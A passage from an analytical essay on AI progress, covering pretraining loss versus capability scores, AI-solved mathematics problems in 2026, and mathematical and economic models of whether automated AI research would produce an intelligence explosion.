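| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview and the best internal model | 0.025 | 0.043 |

机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Loss fell faster than in the previous two years, but less than three times as fast. Even that estimate may be too high, because it compares a released model with an unreleased one, and the released model may have been finished months before its launch. If a general speed-up in research had caused OpenAI's sevenfold change, Anthropic's change would probably have been closer to that.

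### Why capability scores kept rising smoothly

Before 2026, OpenAI's models improved a lot while their loss barely changed. 机器之心 gives the following scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

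The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which taught the models to reason at length before they answered. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan, who concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

On December 5 METR published a possible explanation for why the capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a capability test lets the model write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and models differ in how well they use that many tokens. OpenAI's record fits this explanation.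 Its models learned to use more tokens well in 2024 and 2025, and their individual predictions improved in 2026, so ability could keep rising at a fairly even rate while the source of the gains changed.

Improvement on the indices did speed up at individual companies, as the blogger nostalgebraist observed in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. A single doubling from a new training method gives much less reason to expect further acceleration than a self-reinforcing speed-up would.

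A scaling law for pretraining covers only part of what computing power can do. Ord's argument is sound as a description of loss, but between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI found a way to use computing power that greatly improved its models and barely affected their loss.

### More computing or better methods

The relation between task length and training compute overstates the effect of computing power, because algorithms, training data and other factors improved at the same time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

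Researchers multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about 14-fold. Relative to effective compute, the seven-month trend in time horizons has an exponent of about 0.45, meaning that each doubling of effective compute made tasks 1.4 times as long. The November pace gives an exponent of about 0.87, or 1.8 times as long. Both exponents are below 1, so returns are diminishing, which the comparison with raw computing power had hidden. Because the relationship is still a power law, task length grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. The second exponent is probably too high, since the efficiency estimate stops in 2023 and algorithms seem to have improved faster since then.

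The effects of better methods and more computing power can't always be separated, because some better methods help only in large models. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and used estimates from other papers for the rest. Together, these results explained a factor of less than 100.

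Most of the missing gains depended on scale. The biggest came from replacing LSTMs, older neural networks that read text one token at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers widened as computing power grew, because their loss fell more steeply than that of LSTMs. Once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this dependence on scale, they could account for a factor of 6,930.

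Suppose that a new method's saving grows as C^0.2. If it saves nothing in an experiment with 10¹⁵ operations, it will cut the compute needed for a 10²⁵-operation run by a factor of 100. Someone who worked only with small models would conclude that the method was useless. As with the chess programs, no single number describes how much the algorithm improved. If training compute had stopped growing in 2012, much of the algorithmic progress since then would have saved very little compute.

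If many improvements emerge only at new scales, algorithmic progress would slow down a lot whenever training compute stopped growing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks this is still possible, though METR's investigation of research at Anthropic found no foreseeable bottlenecks, which is some evidence against it.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that methods can also advance quickly without larger training runs. McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. Kaplan explains that algorithmic progress has dominated, so much that a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

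This makes it harder to say simply how much a doubling of computing power improves ability. If the best models of 2026 took less training compute than a leading model of 2025, their gains came from something other than more training compute. But those gains may still have required a lot of computing power. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. The total for one training run leaves out the thousands of smaller runs researchers used to plan it.

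### The mathematical problems of 2026

Most benchmarks contain tasks that somebody already knows how to do. Open problems in mathematics don't, and in 2026 AI solved several famous ones.

| Problem | First stated | AI result in 2026 | Years unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | disproof, May | 80 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | counterexample, by July | 87 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | proof, November | 167 |
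| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | about 2009 | proof, November | about 17 |
| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | decades ago | algorithm, November | decades |

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The Jacobian conjecture proposed a test for when a polynomial transformation can be reversed by another polynomial. The AI model Fable helped find a case in three dimensions where the test fails. The Riemann hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are distributed.

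The other two come from computer science. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be on typical inputs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an Anthropic model on the third day of a run. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

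The number of years a problem has stayed unsolved is a poor measure of its difficulty. The 17-year-old conjecture was settled months after the two that were over 80 years old. A more basic reason is that open problems get older every year without getting harder. The Riemann hypothesis was 40 years older in 2020 than in 1980 but no harder, and mathematicians had better tools for attacking it. Age is also a weak guide to how many people worked on a problem, or whether they were looking in the right direction. Many mathematicians had tried to prove the Jacobian conjecture, which was impossible in three or more dimensions.

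The timing is more informative. If the claim is right, problems of increasing difficulty should be solved at regular intervals as computing power doubles. These problems had been open for between 17 and 167 years, and then were solved within about seven months, when training compute for frontier models would have grown only about two and a half times. Either the problems were much closer in difficulty than anyone thought, or AI systems advanced through many levels of difficulty in that time. Part of the explanation could be that once AI systems could do research mathematics at all, they had a century's backlog of unsolved problems to try. These included some that people might have solved if they had happened on the right idea. The pace could slow once AI has solved the problems within its reach.

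All five problems have answers that an expert or a computer can check. This helps AI in particular, because reinforcement learning depends on a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and coding but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. A list of proofs and counterexamples will therefore make AI look better at research in general than it is.

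That doesn't make the results less impressive. The answers would have been just as checkable if a person had found them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The difficulty was all in the search, and doing a brute-force search on faster computers wouldn't have overcome it.

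Famous successes also don't show how often AI fails. A fair test on a fixed list of problems would count the failures too. OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems it tried for its October release.

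## Models of computers that speed up their own improvement

A machine that can solve research problems can also work on building better machines. Progress in building them then depends on how good the current machines are, so how quickly the problem gets harder matters even more.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in November 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. Yudkowsky had written that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, so intelligence goes to infinity. Hanson replied that the outcome depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. The difficulty could grow so fast that smarter beings would take longer to make the next improvement.

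Yudkowsky (1996) answered with a calculation. Computing power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research as well as people, it doubles every two years of the researchers' own subjective time, and faster computers fit more subjective time into each calendar year. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year:

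2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computing power would therefore become infinite after four years. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model in 1985.

The sum is four only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the work required for the previous one.

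| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years taken by the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinite after 4 years |
| 15% more | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | infinite after 4.7 years |
| twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
| three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | each doubling takes longer |

The bottom row is Hanson's possibility, and Wallace argued for the row above it in *The Curve of Capability*. Each generation of chips takes about twice as much computing to design as the last, which cancels the benefit of designing it on faster chips. So if the claim holds for computer design, the feedback loop produces an ordinary Moore's law.

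In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam gives the example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant. This fits Wallace's argument, but people still did much of the work, and they didn't get faster with each generation of chips.

In September 1998 Hanson objected that if hardware improved in proportion to the research done on it, its doubling time should have shortened as the research staff grew, and he saw no sign of this. He also didn't expect that doubling the staff next year would halve the doubling time. Hanson had no figures, but Bloom and colleagues later measured an 18-fold rise in chip research. If improvement were proportional to research, that rise would have cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks, but the doubling time held steady.

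That rules out the top row of the table, but the chip record fits the second row, with about 15% more research for each doubling. At that rate, faster researchers would easily outpace the growing difficulty. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes that everything speeds up along with the researchers, including the factories that make each new chip.

In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback and didn't defend it as a forecast. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still thought the scenario was pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

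### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the argument into differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed. One discovery might halve the work an algorithm does, for example, and another might double the number of components that fit on a chip. Speed is then exponential in knowledge:

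V = e^W

If people add knowledge at a constant rate, V grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. If computers add it instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

dW/dt = V, which gives V = −1/t

Here t is negative and rises to zero. Speed is 0.01 at t = −100, 1 at t = −1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite at t = 0. If people keep working at a steady pace alongside the computers, early growth looks like an ordinary Moore's law, but speed still becomes infinite.

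Moravec thought it was surely too optimistic to assume that computing speed grows exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W), because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of it may take more computing. He also tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge (V = W²), growth again becomes infinite in a finite time. Speed could follow this rule if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

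Moravec discussed the mathematics with Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Their exchange appeared in 2003. They considered exponents from 1 to 2, and Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to make growth infinite. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that any exponent above 1 will do. He wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and started x at 1:

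dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

x = (n/(n − t))^n

At t = n the denominator is zero and x is infinite. For larger n, the exponent is closer to 1 and x becomes infinite later.

| Exponent | n | Time for x to grow a thousandfold | Time at which x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 6.9 | never |
| 1.01 | 100 | 6.7 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

With an exponent of 1.01, the first thousandfold rise takes almost as long as it does under exponential growth. The two would be hard to distinguish from records covering ten doublings, although only growth with the 1.01 exponent reaches infinity in a finite time.

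Moravec also looked for growth between these two kinds. If the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of x,

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)

x = e^(e^t − 1)

This is a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at all times. Its growth rate grows exponentially, which is how Kurzweil describes technological progress, so his description doesn't imply a literal singularity. But squaring the logarithmic factor makes x infinite at t = 1.

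### How difficulty changes the exponent

In Yudkowsky's calculation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to computing power, so dx/dt = x². Rising difficulty can be added by dividing by the work each doubling needs. If that work grows as x^h, then

dx/dt = x² / x^h = x^(2 − h)

With h = 0.5 the exponent is 1.5, and x still becomes infinite in a finite time. With h = 1, a computer twice as fast needs to do twice as much work for the next doubling, so growth is exponential. With h = 1.5 the exponent is ½, and x grows roughly as the square of time. Difficulty that rises as a power of x can therefore prevent an explosion, but growth continues, and it is faster than linear if h is less than 2.

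If difficulty rises exponentially with x, it eventually outweighs any power of x, and growth becomes roughly logarithmic. Under dx/dt = e^(−x), starting from zero, x takes about 22,000 units of time to reach 10 and about 485 million to reach 20. A logarithm eventually falls below every positive power of time, even t^0.001.

"Exponentially harder" can mean two things. If each doubling of x takes a fixed multiple of the work the previous doubling took, difficulty is a power of x and an explosion is still possible. If each added unit of x takes a fixed multiple of the work the previous unit took, self-improvement slows almost to a stop.

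A post by CITP models machine design on chess, where exponential growth in computing brought linear gains in rating. If machines improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of their intelligence, raising intelligence from a thousand to a million only doubles the rate. Intelligence then grows as t × log t, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. But this result depends on measuring the gain in rating points. The odds of winning grow roughly as computing power to the power 0.6, so measuring the gain by odds instead gives dx/dt = x^0.6, and intelligence grows as about t^2.5. Chess doesn't suggest an explosion on either scale, but growth is much faster when the gain is measured by odds.

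### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with every gain helping immediately. In practice, engineers have to finish a chip or train a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each such cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite if it has a minimum, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

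Suppose x starts at 2 and increases by x² in each round. It grows to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first three rounds and continues to grow without bound, but it is finite after every round. In the continuous version, dx/dt = x², x becomes infinite in a finite time.

Shortening each round of improvement can make growth infinite in a finite time, but only if the rounds shrink fast enough. Infinitely many rounds lasting ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, would finish within one year. If the rounds instead lasted 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

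Yudkowsky's calculation changes if a factory needs at least three months to produce each new generation of chips. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, but every later doubling takes three months. Computing power then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year, instead of becoming infinite after four years.

Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI. Growth would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as machines took over the work and shortened each round of improvement. It would become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off. Limits on training data, chips or algorithms could make it level off well before AI reached any limit of intelligence itself. AI could be disruptive without infinite growth, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year.

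### Naam's successor machines

Naam argues against an intelligence explosion by considering how the work of designing a mind grows with its intelligence. Suppose designing intelligence is an n² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design. Suppose also that a team builds an AI twice as able as the whole team, and that the AI then designs its own successor.

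In the original version of the post, which Gwern quotes, Naam concluded that the successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Because the AI can do twice the team's work, he took the square root of 2, which is 1.41, or about 70% of the AI's own level of 2. But the team, at level 1, had just built a machine at level 2, so a designer with twice the team's ability should be able to build one above level 2. Gwern adds that the AI could match its own intelligence with little effort by copying itself.

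Naam's updated post corrects the figure. The successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI that designed it, the next one gains 19%, and the gains keep shrinking until they add up to one doubling. In a formula,

successor's level = 2 × √(designer's level)

The levels are 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. They level off because of both the squared difficulty and the formula's assumptions that every designer has the same hardware and the same amount of time, and starts from nothing.

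Suppose that reaching level x takes (x/2)² units of work, where one unit is the amount the original team did. The table compares Naam's model with two variations. In one, each AI adds its work to what its predecessors have already done. In the other, each AI starts from scratch, but the available hardware doubles with each successor.

| Generation of AI | Naam's model | Work accumulates | Hardware doubles |
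|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 32 |
| Later generations | level off at 4 | gain nearly 2 each | double each time |

Knowledge normally accumulates, and an AI could begin with its own design and all the research behind it, so the levelling off seems to result from the starting assumption. The last column assumes that hardware keeps growing, which needs a reason, but Gwern considers fixed resources less realistic because a capable AI could get more computing power. Naam says in a follow-up post that its calculations leave out new hardware acquired over time.

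Naam also wrote that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. That is true if a takeoff has to continue forever, but if difficulty grows with an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the same model levels off at 2¹¹, or 2,048, times the original team's ability. Gwern argues that this final level matters more than whether growth has a limit. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cats' brains, and although each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the last, the extra neurons let humans change the planet.

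### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Thorstad

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. The philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption this needs, which he called the proportionality thesis. As quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the thesis says that within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence brings an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

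Under the thesis, an AI 10% more intelligent than its designers can design one 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and grows tenfold in about 25. If each gain led to one half as large, the increases would be 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and intelligence would level off about 21% above that of the original designers. Naam's model violates the thesis in much the same way, since a gain of 100% leads to one of about 40% and then one of 19%.

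Chalmers supported the thesis by noting that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design, as with Alan Turing and an average person. This is reasonable evidence about one range of ability, but the thesis requires the ratio to hold over many generations, all but the first of which are beyond human experience. The thesis also puts no limit on how long each generation takes. If each successor took twice as long to design as the last, progress would be very slow even with proportional gains.

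Yudkowsky asks how much an AI gains by investing its own intelligence in improving itself. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k new ones. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few neutrons were released late. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediately released neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it arrives, as in Ord's model. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for intelligence and doesn't argue that it works like uranium.

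- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. On this view, most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing for linear gains, so an AI that invests w units of work gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.91. Reinvesting it raises the return by less than 0.01.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. Economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, although millions of intelligent people have been reinvesting their discoveries all that time. A single AI would contribute little compared with everyone else.
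- With k far above 1, there is an explosion. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could.

Yudkowsky, who argues for an intelligence explosion, calls his own short version of the evolutionary argument incredibly oversimplified. The argument still counts against the view that every improvement in intelligence takes exponentially more work than the last. But evolution improved brains by natural selection, without understanding them, so the time it took is weak evidence about how hard the next improvement would be for an engineer.

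The argument for a fizzle is close to the claim, but it also assumes that the AI's own gains are the main source of new computing power. Under the claim alone, computing power can grow exponentially for other reasons, and progress stays steady.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the claim that growth could keep accelerating for long is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, and one slow part of the research process can hold back the rest. Chips and energy supplies also have physical limits, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers can do. Thorstad thinks Chalmers doesn't overcome these reasons for doubt.

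These are good reasons not to treat an explosion as the default. But they don't show that the feedback must be too weak to cause one, because rising difficulty slows progress only if it rises faster than the machines' ability to do research. Physical limits don't determine how much improvement happens before growth reaches them. Whether improvement counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as in chess. To decide between Thorstad and Yudkowsky, we would need to measure how much research each improvement takes and how much extra research it makes possible.

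### The economists' version

Economists compare these two quantities with a formula for producing ideas that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed for a given result halves. R is research effort. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for crowding, where researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R is constant, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so when β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

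Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is therefore proportional to A, and

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1 − β) = A^(1 + λ − β)

This is Moravec's equation with a different exponent. Progress accelerates if the exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, or how many times efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the same condition as r > 1.

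Suppose that nobody duplicates work and that the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. If r is 0.7, that doubling raises efficiency by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but 1.62 times as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2/1.62, or 1.23, times as long, which is about 15 months. If r is 1.4, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.64, and the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long, or about 9 months.

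| Doubling of cumulative research | r = 0.7: months taken | r = 0.7: efficiency afterwards | r = 1.4: months taken | r = 1.4: efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 1.6× | 12 | 2.6× |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 2.6× | 9.1 | 7.0× |
| 3rd | 18.2 | 4.3× | 6.9 | 18× |
| 4th | 22.4 | 7.0× | 5.2 | 48× |

With r = 1.4, an endless series of doublings takes just over four years, so efficiency becomes infinite in the model. With r = 0.7, efficiency reaches seven times its starting level after five and a half years, but its percentage growth keeps slowing without ever stopping, so Good's explosion doesn't happen even though machines do all the research.

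With r = 1, every doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, because each needs twice as much research as the last and there are twice as many researchers to do it. Wallace made the same argument about chip design, and the claim implies the same for AI research. But growth stays steady only if r is exactly 1. Under a rule given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), each 1% added to cumulative research changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, so the rate rises by 0.4% when r is 1.4 and falls by 0.3% when r is 0.7. Many estimates of r for AI software are close to 1, where a small measurement error can change whether growth is predicted to speed up or slow down.

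r may not stay constant, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 eventually as a technology approaches its limits. They give human population as an earlier example of accelerating growth. The number of people doubled from about 200 million to 400 million in 1,100 years. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because a larger population grew more food and also discovered better ways to grow it. Growth then slowed, largely because people chose to have fewer children. A model based only on food and ideas would have left out that choice, and someone fitting a curve to the early doublings might have predicted an infinite population within a few decades.

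Besides developing better algorithms, AI could increase its own research effort by designing better chips and controlling robots that build more of them. Davidson and colleagues add the r values for software, chip technology and chip production together. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.6, neither would be enough alone to make progress accelerate, but together they would give 1.3. The total doesn't show how soon the acceleration would begin, because a new algorithm might be usable within days, whereas a better chip needs a production line.

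### When one part of the research doesn't speed up

The formula for r treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10%, but research speeds up at most tenfold, even with unlimited computing power. This is Amdahl's law, with people doing the serial part. The limit is higher if some substitution between tasks is possible, and at the degree of substitution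 Tadepalli uses, it is about 370 times the original speed.

Greater capability raises this ceiling, but reaching it still takes work. When AI can do more kinds of task, a fixed number of chips has to cover them all, and each task gets less computing power. So efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Each has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines whether the acceleration continues. The model covers only the computing power used to run AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would stop the acceleration first.

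Cunningham and colleagues represent the process as a chain. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along the chain gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates if

direct effect of A on new discoveries + strength of the loop > 1

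Suppose the direct effect is 0.3. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1%, the loop adds 0.5 × 1, for a total of 0.8. Progress slows down because the total is below 1. If AI later becomes more useful to researchers, so that a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.6%, the total rises to 1.1 and progress begins to accelerate. The total can fall below 1 again if people, data or computing power become the bottleneck.

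The loop can also run through the rest of the economy, since better AI raises output, and higher output pays for more research and chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

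## Measured effects on AI research and the wider economy

If AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Nobody can measure r under those conditions yet, because people still do part of the work, but past records show how much software improved each time the human research behind it doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gathers such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

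| Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

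The estimate that r is 4 is much weaker. Forethought divided 28%, the median yearly improvement of textbook algorithms on very large problems, by 7%, the rough yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers don't design algorithms, so 7% may be far from the true growth in effort spent on algorithms. The result also depends on problem size. Sherry and Thompson's median for problems with a thousand items was only 6% a year, which would put r slightly below 1.

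Forethought adjusted the estimates upward for two reasons. Better training methods multiply the benefit of other improvements, such as ways to make a model produce text faster, which might as much as double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. Forethought's best guess was therefore 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because computing power grew throughout the years the records cover and may have caused some of the progress.

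The adjustments are judgments, and the final range runs from a clear slowdown to an explosion. The table shows what this range implies if AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 30 days.

| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Efficiency after about a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | more than 8 times the start |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | more than 32 times |
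| 1 | the same | about 4,000 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | infinite in the model after 102 days |

Forethought thinks that even with r at 0.7, progress in the first year would be roughly comparable to recent yearly gains from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even if r is below 1, which is too low for an explosion.

Computer chips have had a much higher r. Forethought cites earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Bloom's figures for chip density give a similar value, since density doubled 21 times while yearly research grew 18-fold, or about five doublings of density per doubling of research. But better chips can't be used until factories produce them.

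### Experiments and retraining

Two obstacles could make software improve itself more slowly than one would expect from these numbers. The first is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a few thousand people used before, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

Forethought offers several ways around this. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

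But small experiments would miss any method that helps only in large models, as the transformer's history shows. Forethought raises the related problem that researchers could look for the easiest discoveries at each new scale while computers were growing, but would run out of new scales with a fixed stock of chips. This is a strong reason to doubt the upper half of the range.

The second obstacle is the months it takes to train a new model. Forethought argues that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company can finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes a third as long as the one before, all the runs together take three months. But this requires a thirtyfold gain from every generation, and Forethought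 doesn't show that this is likely. It concludes that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

### Trading researchers for chips

The first obstacle matters less if extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. On the strictest view they can't, because a laboratory with enough chips for ten experiments a day can learn from only ten a day, however many researchers it has.

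A more flexible view treats research as a product of the two inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling it with the same research compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. A thousand times as much labour would make progress 45 times as fast, because the formula sets no limit on progress and assumes that enough labour can always replace an experiment. If some experiments can't be avoided, the formula will work for modest increases in labour but fail for very large ones.

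The speed-up researchers notice in their own work should therefore be larger than the speed-up in the models they produce. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much larger. AI systems improve through more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, tripling their pace through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times.

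Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's progress has been running at double speed, according to a METR study. Cotra, who works at METR, guesses that after several months at this speed, the company now needs about a tenfold increase in labour to maintain it.

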